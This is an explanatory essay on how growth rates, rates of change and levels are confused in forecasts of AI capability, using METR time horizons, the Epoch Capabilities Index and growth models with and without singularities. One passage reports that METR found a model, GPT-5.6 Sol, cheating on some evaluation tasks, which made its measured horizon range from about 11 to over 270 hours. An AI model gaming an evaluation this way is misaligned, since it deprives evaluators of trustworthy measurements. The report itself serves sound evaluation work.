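# Growth Rates and Levels in Forecasts of AI Capability

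## Level, rate of change and growth rate

Researchers make many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) by scoring each year's best system on some scale, drawing a line through the scores and extending it. The line shows how capable the best system is at a given date, how much capability rises in a year, and by what factor it rises. "Progress" can mean any of these, and one can rise while another falls. One commentator may therefore write that AI progress is slowing and another that it has never been faster, both using the same data.

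The *level* is the value of a quantity at a given time, such as the score of the best model available today. The *rate of change* is how much the level rises per unit of time, measured in units such as points or hours per year. The *growth rate* is the rate of change divided by the level. The level's units cancel, so 5% a year means the same thing for a bank balance and a colony of bacteria. *Acceleration* is the change in the rate of change, and it is positive when this year's gain is larger than last year's.

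If L is the level and t is time, the rate of change is the derivative dL/dt, the acceleration is the second derivative d²L/dt², and the growth rate is (dL/dt)/L. Over a whole year, the growth rate is the gain divided by the level at the start of the year.

If a car travels at a steady 100 kilometres an hour and the level is the distance it has covered, the rate of change is constant and the acceleration is zero. The growth rate, however, keeps falling, because the second hour doubles the distance covered and the eleventh adds only a tenth.

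Now take a capability score that stands at 100, then 200, 400 and 700 in successive years.

| Year | Level | Gain over the year | Growth rate over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 100% |
| 3 | 700 | 300 | 75% |

Progress across these four numbers is speeding up or slowing down, depending on the measure. The gains rise every year, so the rate of change is increasing. The growth rate, however, holds at 100% for two years and then drops. Keeping that growth rate would have required a score of 800 in the third year, and the score fell short even though that year had the largest gain so far. Whether there is a plateau also depends on the measure. The growth rate plateaus in the first two years, but the level and the rate of change never do.

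### Doubling times and yearly factors

When the growth rate is constant, the level grows exponentially, following L(t) = L₀e^(gt), where L₀ is the starting level and g is the growth rate. The level multiplies by the same factor in every interval of the same length, so it takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000. This interval is the *doubling time*, equal to ln(2)/g, which writers on AI usually quote instead of the growth rate.

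If the doubling time is four months, the level doubles three times a year, so the yearly factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The continuous growth rate, g in the formula, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time in years, or 0.693 ÷ ⅓ ≈ 2.08 per year. As a check, e^2.08 ≈ 8.

Two different percentages can describe the same growth path, which can be confusing. A quantity that rises eightfold in a year increases by 700% over the year, but its continuous growth rate is 2.08, or 208% a year. The 700% is the total gain divided by the level at the start of the year, while the 208% is the rate of gain at each instant divided by the level at that instant, which rises throughout the year.

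| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Increase over a year | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 100% | 0.69 a year |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 228% | 1.19 a year |
| 4 months | 8 | 700% | 2.08 a year |
| 2 months | 64 | 6,300% | 4.16 a year |

Halving the doubling time from four months to two doubles the growth rate and squares the yearly growth factor, from 8 to 64. "Growing twice as fast" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which quantity doubled.

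### Straight lines and bends on a logarithmic axis

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives ln L = ln L₀ + gt, the equation of a straight line with slope g. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

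The slope of the line on such a chart is the growth rate, so a bend means the growth rate has changed. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is getting shorter. If it bends downward but still climbs, the growth rate has fallen but the level is still rising. The level has plateaued only where the line is horizontal.

Plotted on a linear axis, the series 100, 200, 400, 700 curves upward. On a logarithmic axis, the first two steps are the same height and the third is about four-fifths as high, so the line becomes less steep. A reader who does not check the axis can easily misread the trend.

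### Three ways to put a number on capability

All of this presupposes a level to measure, and AI capability has no natural unit. Researchers mostly use one of three substitutes.

The oldest of these measures is the percentage score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Scores are compared in percentage points and cannot exceed 100%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that during 2025 the best systems went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test at doctoral level, they went from about 75% to 85%. The gain on the first test was twice as large in percentage points (20 against 10), but about 30 times as large relative to the starting score (400% against 13%).

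Models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark, and scores on the harder test that replaces it are not comparable with the old ones. This leaves "nothing to draw a long-term trend line on", as the newsletter Second Thoughts put it in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The other two measures are attempts to solve this problem.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses the *time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a skilled person anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them and ran each AI model about eight times per task. For each model they then fitted an S-shaped curve to its results:

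probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in human working time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* against reading it as the time an AI can work alone, because AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. In November 2026 METR added tasks that are far longer and more open-ended than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

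The third measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The index combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into a single score for each model. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the statistical method, which estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. A model counts as capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models score poorly on it. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The ECI is measured in points on a scale with no maximum, which Epoch AI fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

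The choice of 130 and 150 is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, and a percentage growth rate of the ECI is meaningless. Its rate of change, in points a year, can still be compared between periods. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR finding that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the index, have been "growing at an estimated 1.9x" the earlier rate. This means that the number of points gained per year nearly doubled, not the scores themselves.

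### Levels and growth rates on METR's chart

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis against each model's release date, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), which is equivalent to growth by a factor of about 3.4 per year (2.9 to 4.6).

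The same paper has a neat case of levels that differ while growth rates agree. If a model must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, its horizon is four to six times shorter, yet the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast. On the chart these are two parallel lines. Someone who wants to know how long a task to entrust to a model will get very different answers from them, and someone who asks how quickly that length is growing will get the same one. (Equal multiples need not be equally hard steps, though: Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than that from 30 minutes to 5 hours.)

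Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the line than in the horizon of any one model, because unusually easy or hard tasks raise or lower all the models' measured horizons together. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

This reassurance applies much less to a slope taken from a few recent points than to the long-run trend. Writing for METR nine months after the paper came out, one of its main authors estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in that time. That is 2.6 doublings, or a doubling time of 3.5 months. He also estimated that the usual error on a single horizon is a factor of about two in either direction. If the later figure were double the true value and the earlier one correct, the true increase would be threefold and the doubling time 5.7 months.

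A single point above the trend line is weak evidence that growth has accelerated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon of 12 hours was above the previous trend and contributed to talk of an acceleration. METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the high estimate may reflect faster growth or just noise.

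Critics of the chart can dispute the level, the growth rate or both. Ramez Naam disputes both in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work and so overstate what AI can do now. He also argues that in OpenAI's internal data, the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The second criticism matters more for a forecast, because overstating real ability by a constant factor would not change the doubling time, but a factor that grew every month would mean that real ability was growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence of slower growth.

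### Two opposite errors

Some readers of such trends mistake a constant growth rate for constant capability. A straight line on METR's log-scale chart means the growth rate is constant, but a reader who hears that growth "is not accelerating" may conclude that AI has stalled. Suppose the time horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months. It will be 8 hours in a year, 64 in two years and 512 in three. The growth rate stays the same, but the gain in the third year, 448 hours, is 64 times the gain in the first. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, describes researchers and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is tapering off. If the line became less steep but kept rising, the horizon would still be growing, and the yearly gains might be growing too.

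The opposite error is to assume that a positive growth rate means rapid gains without limit. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who infers very short timelines from "rapid, exponential growth in recent years" on METR's measure, the ECI and a third metric. That inference also requires the growth rate to stay near its recent value, which a fit to past data cannot establish. At a growth rate of 1% a year, a quantity takes about 70 years to double. A growth rate can even stay positive forever while the level approaches a ceiling it never passes.

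The measured quantity also differs from the one people care about. Second Thoughts complained that readers widely took METR's original study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, though it had measured something much narrower. The METR author adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human work to fix.

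## What a slowdown in growth implies about the level

Someone who reports that AI progress has levelled off may mean that the newest systems are no more capable than last year's. They may also mean that the growth rate has stopped rising, in which case the systems are still improving by the same factor every year. A short argument leads from a flat growth rate to a dramatic forecast:

1. The quantity that has levelled off is the growth rate of capability.
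2. It has levelled off above zero.
3. It will stay there.
4. So capability will grow fast and without bound.

If a growth rate stays constant and positive forever, the level grows without bound, but not necessarily fast, because the rate can be tiny. The assumptions that the rate is constant, positive and permanent can each be false.

### From a flat growth rate to unlimited capability

A flat line on a chart of progress often shows a rate of change. A score that gains ten points every year has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

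Computer chess behaved this way. A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, last updated in January 2018, charts the strength of chess programs since the 1980s on the Elo scale, where a player 100 points ahead should beat the other 64% of the time. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially. Anyone who mistook the steady yearly gain in points for a steady percentage growth rate would have forecast ratings that were far too high.

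If the flat quantity really is a growth rate, the level is still rising only if that rate is above zero. METR's data rule out zero growth for the period since 2023 as a whole. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 95% interval for the doubling time over that period, with an upper bound of 161 days. The latest readings are harder to interpret because a measured horizon stops rising when the test has too few tasks that the models cannot do, even if their ability is still improving. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its suite of 228 tasks, and only five of those tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's online reference page *METR Benchmarking*.

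According to the same page, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored about 17 hours that spring. Depending on the scoring rule, the frontier had stayed the same, risen fourfold, or risen more than fifteenfold. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and nobody can infer a growth rate from them.

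The growth rate may not stay where it is, since growth could either slow down or speed up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Spending on reinforcement learning could then no longer grow much faster than the total. Growth could also speed up. METR (2026) sees some merit in the argument that an AI as general as a human would have an infinite time horizon, which would require growth to become superexponential at some point.

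A forecast seldom needs the growth rate to hold forever. If horizons slowed from tenfold to threefold growth a year, they would still be 27 times as long after three years. The observation that nothing grows exponentially forever therefore refutes a claim of growth "without bound", but not a three-year forecast. To refute that forecast, a critic needs a reason to expect growth to slow within the three years, and by enough to matter.

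### Unlimited growth can be slow

The Princeton CITP post uses a savings account to distinguish exponential growth from an explosion. Money that earns 1% a year grows exponentially, but its owner never suddenly becomes rich. A deposit of $1,000 grows to about $2,700 in a century and about $21 million in a thousand years. The balance has no ceiling, but this is irrelevant to any saver with a normal lifespan.

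Rapid growth in a quantity may have only modest effects if the quantity is just a means to something else. The post's example is computing power, which grew by about 60% a year for several decades, for a total increase of roughly ten-billion-fold. The author argues that this was important but did not fundamentally change human existence, because people want health and other goods, and additional computing power improves these with sharply diminishing returns.

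The post also considers a machine that improves itself. If designing better machines resembles chess, exponential increases in the designer's intelligence yield only linear increases in its design performance. The rate of change of intelligence is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so after a time T the level has grown roughly as T × log T, only slightly faster than linearly. The author found it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind but conceded that nobody can know for sure.

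Even if that assumption is wrong, the mathematical example is useful because it shows that a machine's intelligence can rise without limit while its growth rate falls towards zero.

### From slowing growth to a ceiling

That example also shows that slowing growth does not imply that capability is near its ceiling, though people often infer this. For a ceiling to exist, the growth rate has to fall to zero quickly enough, and a short derivation shows how quickly.

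The growth rate g is the derivative of ln L, the slope of the curve on a logarithmic axis. Integrating it from time 0 to time t, which means adding it up over every instant, gives the total rise in the logarithm of the level:

ln L(t) − ln L₀ = ∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the level itself:

L(t) = L₀ × exp(∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds)

The integral is the area under a graph of the growth rate. If the growth rate is never negative, as with a record such as the best score so far, the level approaches a ceiling of L₀ × e^A when this area approaches a finite total A, and grows without limit when the area does. Dividing the area by ln 2 gives the number of doublings, so a ceiling exists only if a finite number of doublings lie ahead.

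If the growth rate falls and then settles at any positive value, even 1% a year, the area under the growth-rate curve is infinite and the level has no ceiling. If the growth rate falls to zero, whether the level has a ceiling depends on how fast the rate falls.

Suppose two paths both start at a growth rate of 8x a year (ln 8 ≈ 2.08 in continuous terms), and the growth rate halves on both in the first year.

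On the halving path, the growth rate keeps halving every year, so g(t) = 2.08 × 2^(−t). The area under this curve is 2.08/ln 2, which is exactly 3 because 2.08 is ln 8 rounded, and ln 8 = 3 ln 2. The level can therefore never exceed e³ (about 20) times its starting value.

On the fading path, the growth rate falls as g(t) = 2.08/(1 + t). It is half its starting value after one year, a third after two and a quarter after three. The area under this curve up to time t is 2.08 × ln(1 + t), which grows more and more slowly but without limit, so the level, L₀ × (1 + t)^2.08, has no ceiling.

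| Years | Halving path (multiple of start) | Fading path (multiple of start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 41.5 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 146 |
| Limit | 20.1 | none |

After one year the halving path, which has a ceiling, is slightly ahead. The first three doubling times would hardly help an observer tell the two paths apart, since they are 4.5, 6.2 and 9.7 months on the halving path and 4.7, 6.6 and 9.2 months on the fading path. The fourth doubling takes two years on the halving path and 13 months on the fading path. A fifth takes another 18 months on the fading path and never happens on the halving path.

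The two paths do not differ by a factor of two, METR's usual error on a single horizon, until the fifth year.

### How near a ceiling is

Even where a ceiling exists, slowing growth does not show that it is close. On the halving path, the growth rate has fallen by half at the end of the first year, but the level still has a 4.5-fold rise ahead of it. If the growth rate halves at regular intervals, the level still has to rise by a factor of e^d, where d is the number of doublings it would complete in one such interval at its current growth rate. A modest error in the estimated speed of the slowdown therefore greatly changes the estimated ceiling. With three doublings a year and a growth rate that halves every year, the factor is e³, or about 20. If the growth rate halves every two years instead, the factor is e⁶, or about 400, and if it halves every three years, the factor is e⁹, or about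 8,000.

A ceiling can also be too high to matter in practice. Suppose the growth rate falls slightly faster than on the fading path, as 2.08/(1 + t)^1.1. The area under the curve is then finite, at 20.8, so the level has a ceiling of 8¹⁰ times its starting value, or roughly a billion. After ten years the level has risen about 84-fold. For someone planning a decade ahead, this bounded path looks much more like the unbounded one than like the path that stops at 20.

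Slower growth does not necessarily mean smaller gains. If L is the level and g is its growth rate, the level changes at a rate of g × L, and the derivative of that rate is (dg/dt + g²) × L. Yearly gains therefore keep rising as long as g is greater than its own proportional rate of decline, −(dg/dt)/g.

On the halving path, the growth rate starts at 2.08 a year and declines at a constant continuous rate of 0.69 a year. It drops below 0.69 after about 19 months, when the level has reached 7.4 times its starting value, and from then on the gains shrink. On the fading path, the growth rate stays about twice its own continuous rate of decline, so the gains keep rising, even though the growth rate alone would show only a slowdown over the first ten years. The level gains 3.2 times its starting value in the first year, 5.6 times in the second and about 26 times in the tenth.

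### Confusing a flow with a stock

People make related mistakes in settings much simpler than AI. Researchers who study these mistakes distinguish a stock, such as the water in a bath, from the flows that fill and drain it. The bath keeps filling as long as more water runs in than out, even if someone is slowly closing the tap.

In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute. Most participants could find the minute in which the most people entered. Far fewer could find the moment when the most people were inside, which comes when departures begin to outnumber arrivals. Many participants assumed that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows, an error the researchers call the correlation heuristic. The researchers concluded that trouble reading graphs,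 unfamiliar subject matter and low motivation did not explain the mistakes.

An earlier study, Sterman and Booth Sweeney's *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007), found the same habit among graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students read a short description of how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, then sketched the emissions that would produce a scenario in which its concentration rises and then stabilises. Emissions must fall until they match the amount that oceans and plants remove, but most students kept emissions above removal indefinitely, which would make the concentration keep rising.

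A reader who expects capability to flatten when its growth rate does is making a similar mistake. This version involves an extra step, because a growth rate must be multiplied by the current level to give a flow. The experiments tested flows, not growth rates, so they suggest why the mistake is tempting but cannot show how often readers of AI charts make it.

### METR's series for 2025

METR's measurements for 2025 show an apparent slowdown of this kind. METR measured the horizons below on its enlarged suite of 228 tasks and published them in January 2026. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) lists the release dates of the first three models. The gains and doubling times are calculated from the horizons and release dates.

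| Model | Release in 2025 | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Gain in minutes | Doubling time over the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 (32–106) | | |
| o3 | 16 April | 121 (74–201) | 61 | 50 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 (117–480) | 93 | 137 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 (170–729) | 106 | 188 days |

Each step added more to the horizon than the one before, while the doubling time nearly quadrupled. But the first step, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, took only 51 days, and the later steps took 113 and 109. The horizon grew by about 1.2 minutes per day over the first step, 0.8 over the second and 1.0 over the third. The daily gain was therefore fairly flat, while the growth rate fell by almost three-quarters.

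Anyone who extended that decline would have been surprised by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's corrected data put its horizon at 719 minutes and lowered Opus 4.5's from 320 minutes to about 293. The horizon had grown about 2.5-fold in about ten weeks, a doubling time of less than two months and close to the pace of early 2025.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the earlier calculation included a penalty that made every model's fitted success curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches the 50% mark at a longer task length, so recent horizons came out too high. Removing the penalty lowered them by up to 20%. Comparing the old figure for Opus 4.5 with the new one for Opus 4.6 would therefore understate the increase as 2.2-fold.

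The four points from 2025 are too imprecise to establish that growth slowed, because METR's intervals are compatible with a slowdown, steady growth or an acceleration. Constant growth from 60 minutes to 320, with a doubling time of 113 days, gives 82 minutes for o3 and 164 for GPT-5, both inside the intervals. Horizons of 65, 80, 150 and 400 minutes also fall inside them, and on that path growth accelerates, with the doubling time shortening from 170 days to 125 and then to 77.

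A growth rate depends on the difference between two levels, and a slowdown is a difference between two growth rates, so errors accumulate with each subtraction. If one horizon is off by a factor of two, that is an error of one doubling. The steps in the table are only 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 doublings, so the supposed slowdown consists of two changes of about 0.2 doublings each. METR adds that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models tend to do well and badly together. That narrows the range of possible paths, but the precision would have to be several times better before changes of 0.2 doublings could be detected.

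METR also reports that the same four models had horizons of 56, 94, 138 and 289 minutes on its older suite of 170 tasks. The doubling times between successive models were 68, 204 and 102 days, so growth slowed and then sped up, rather than slowing steadily as it did in the newer series. Much of the difference comes from GPT-5, whose horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks in METR's data fell between one and four hours, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place.

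Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model can move through that range easily and then appear to slow down. That explanation does not fit these figures, because all four horizons in the table are already longer than 30 minutes.

The jump to Opus 4.6 is at least as uncertain as the slowdown before it. After the correction, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is still very wide, at 5.3 to 60.6 hours according to Metavert, and the interval for Opus 4.5 is 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR also recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic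 told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. Still, if Opus 4.5's horizon hardly changes, leaving out the public tasks lengthens the doubling time between the two models from less than two months to about four.

The shape of the fitted curve has a similar effect. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

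The apparent growth rate also depends on which models the series includes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came out within weeks of Opus 4.6, with horizons of 6.4 and 5.7 hours in the data that Metavert reproduces. A series of every release would show the horizon falling by about half, while a series of the best model so far stays flat until Claude Mythos Preview in April. A best-so-far series always rises in steps, with no growth between them, so a few flat months are normal.

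Longer task lists would reduce these errors only if METR also knew how long the tasks take. METR had timed people on just five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, they distort the horizons of the strongest models most. According to a colleague writing in METR's discussion of the measure's limitations, METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that this bias could lead METR to misjudge how much growth accelerated in 2025.

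## What growth models without a ceiling predict

METR's horizons for 2025 fit a slowdown, steady growth or an acceleration, so a forecaster who extends them has to choose a growth model. The simplest models have no ceiling, and in most of them the rate of change depends only on the current level. That is a natural assumption for AI systems that help build their successors, since a more capable system should help more.

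One equation covers most of these models:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the level, k is a positive constant, and the exponent p describes the returns to a higher level. Doubling A doubles the rate of change when p is 1, less than doubles it when p is smaller, and more than doubles it when p is larger. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from this equation in a mathematical study of self-improving AI and shows how economic models of AI-assisted research can reduce to it.

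Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(p−1). As the level rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

### From linear to hyperbolic growth

With p = 0, growth is linear. The rate of change is always k, so A(t) = A₀ + kt, where A₀ is the starting level. The growth rate, k/A, falls towards zero. The level eventually passes any finite value but is finite at every date.

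Values of p between 0 and 1 give power-law growth, in which the level eventually rises in proportion to a fixed power of time. For any p other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

If p is ½, the outer exponent is 2 and the curve is quadratic. If p is 0.9, the level eventually grows as the tenth power of time. That can look explosive for a while, but the growth rate still falls towards zero, so every exponential overtakes the curve in the end. The fading path in the previous section, which rose 146-fold in ten years, follows this equation with p at about 0.52.

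At p = 1, growth is exponential: A(t) = A₀e^(kt), with a constant growth rate of k. Economists call this a knife-edge case, because p has to be exactly 1. Values of p just above and below 1 are hard to tell apart, though. With an initial growth rate of 1 a year, the level after ten years is about 13,800 times its starting value for p = 0.99, 22,000 times for p = 1, and 37,600 times for p = 1.01. Only the curve with p = 1.01 ever becomes infinite, which happens after 100 years.

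No value of p produces double-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential, but other equations do, for example dA/dt = A(1 + ln A). Starting from a level of 1, the solution is A(t) = e^(e^t − 1), and the growth rate, e^t, grows exponentially. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the level is finite at every date.

Any p above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. The factor 1 − p in the general solution is then negative, so the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at a finite date, when the level becomes infinite. This finite-time singularity arrives after a time

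t* = 1 / ((p − 1) × g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a more general result. If the rate of change is always at least k × A^p, with p above 1, the singularity comes no later than t*.

The singular date depends so heavily on p that a forecaster who knows only that p is slightly above 1 cannot tell whether the singularity is years or generations away. For a quantity that now doubles every four months, g₀ is 2.08 a year, so the wait is less than six months if p is 2, nearly five years if p is 1.1, and 48 years if p is 1.01.

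### Five curves from the same start

To compare the models, suppose that five quantities all start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 1 a year.

| Growth | dA/dt | Level after t years | Growth rate | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 + t | 1/(1 + t), falling | No |
| Quadratic | √A | (1 + t/2)² | 1/(1 + t/2), falling | No |
| Exponential | A | e^t | 1, constant | No |
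| Double exponential | A(1 + ln A) | e^(e^t − 1) | e^t, rising | No |
| Hyperbolic | A² | 1/(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t), rising | Yes, after one year |

The curves start out close together and then separate:

| Years | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
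| 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | 595 | |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.25 | 20.1 | 190 million | |
| 5 | 6.00 | 12.3 | 148 | about 10⁶⁴ | |

After half a year, the highest level is only a third above the lowest. An error of a factor of two, which is typical for a single METR horizon, would hide this difference. The hyperbolic level reaches twice the exponential level after about nine months, less than three months before the singularity, and twice the double-exponential level only about six weeks before the singularity. Anyone who waits for clear evidence of hyperbolic growth will therefore get little warning.

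The double-exponential and hyperbolic curves stay close for so long because they start with the same level, growth rate and acceleration. Two years later, the double-exponential curve has reached about 600, and the hyperbolic equation no longer has a meaningful value.

The choice of growth model matters more than anything else in a forecast far from the starting point. Reaching a level of 1,000 takes 999 years if growth is linear, 61 years if it is quadratic, 6.9 years if exponential, 2.1 years if double-exponential, and just under a year if hyperbolic.

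### The condition for a singularity

Ord asks which feature of a growth equation makes the level infinite at a finite date. He replaces A^p with a general function, so that dA/dt = f(A). When the level is A, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, the level becomes infinite at t*. If it is infinite, the level may still grow without bound, but only over unlimited time. Ord calls the requirement of a finite integral the blow-up condition. Anbar Jafari and colleagues use the same test, which mathematicians know as Osgood's criterion. The function f must also be positive at every level from A₀ upwards, or growth would stop at a finite level.

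Timing each successive thousandfold rise shows how the condition works. On the exponential curve, each one takes 6.9 years, so infinitely many take forever. On the hyperbolic curve, the first takes almost a year, the second less than nine hours and the third about half a minute. The times keep shrinking in this way, so infinitely many rises take exactly one year in total.

The double-exponential curve falls between these cases. Its first thousandfold rise takes 2.07 years, and the next three take 0.63, 0.38 and 0.28 years. Later rises keep getting shorter, but roughly in proportion to 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, so their total time grows without limit.

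This is the basis of Ord's main counterexample, dA/dt = A log A. Growth is superexponential when the growth rate eventually passes every fixed value, and here the growth rate is log A, which has no limit. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also has no limit, so there is no singularity. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. (At A₀ = 1 the logarithm is zero and growth never starts, which is why the comparison above uses 1 + ln A instead.)

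With dA/dt = k × A^p, growth is superexponential only if p is above 1, and then there is always a singularity. Forecasters who work only with this equation can easily assume that all superexponential growth leads to a singularity. The Princeton CITP post on exponential growth makes a similar assumption. Its author argued earlier that the growth rate of machine intelligence will not literally become infinite, and so takes exponential growth as "the obvious hypothesis". But growth can be faster than exponential without its rate becoming infinite at a finite date.

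Ord thinks that A log A could plausibly describe AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation because it avoids an infinite level. Ord concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, and that growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate one another's work or ideas get harder to find.

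Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives triple-exponential growth, still without a singularity, and further logarithms can extend the series indefinitely. But raising the last factor in any of these products to a power even slightly above 1 creates a singularity.

Curves with a singularity can also differ greatly in level shortly before it. The table of growth rates that closes *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes dA/dt = e^A, which has a singularity although its level lags behind every hyperbola. Scaled to start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 1 a year, this curve also becomes infinite after one year. One second before then, its level is only about 18, compared with more than 30 million for the hyperbola.

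### What a measured exponent can show

Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose testing for the danger of runaway growth by estimating p from records of capability over time. Here p is an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that accompanies a 1% rise in capability. If p stays above 1 by a fixed margin at every higher level of capability, a singularity follows.

Ord accepts that an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for a coming singularity, and that one below 1 is some evidence against it. He argues that the evidence is weak because whether a singularity occurs depends on the elasticity at all levels up to infinity, while data cover only the levels that systems have already reached. The double-exponential curve, for example, has an elasticity above 1 at every level, but the elasticity falls toward 1 quickly enough to prevent a singularity. It is 2 at the start, 1.13 at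 a level of 1,000 and 1.07 at a level of one million.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and its growth rate is exactly 1 a year until it reaches one billion, after which the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity's level. No measurement could distinguish it from an ordinary exponential for almost 21 years, but it would become infinite one year after that.

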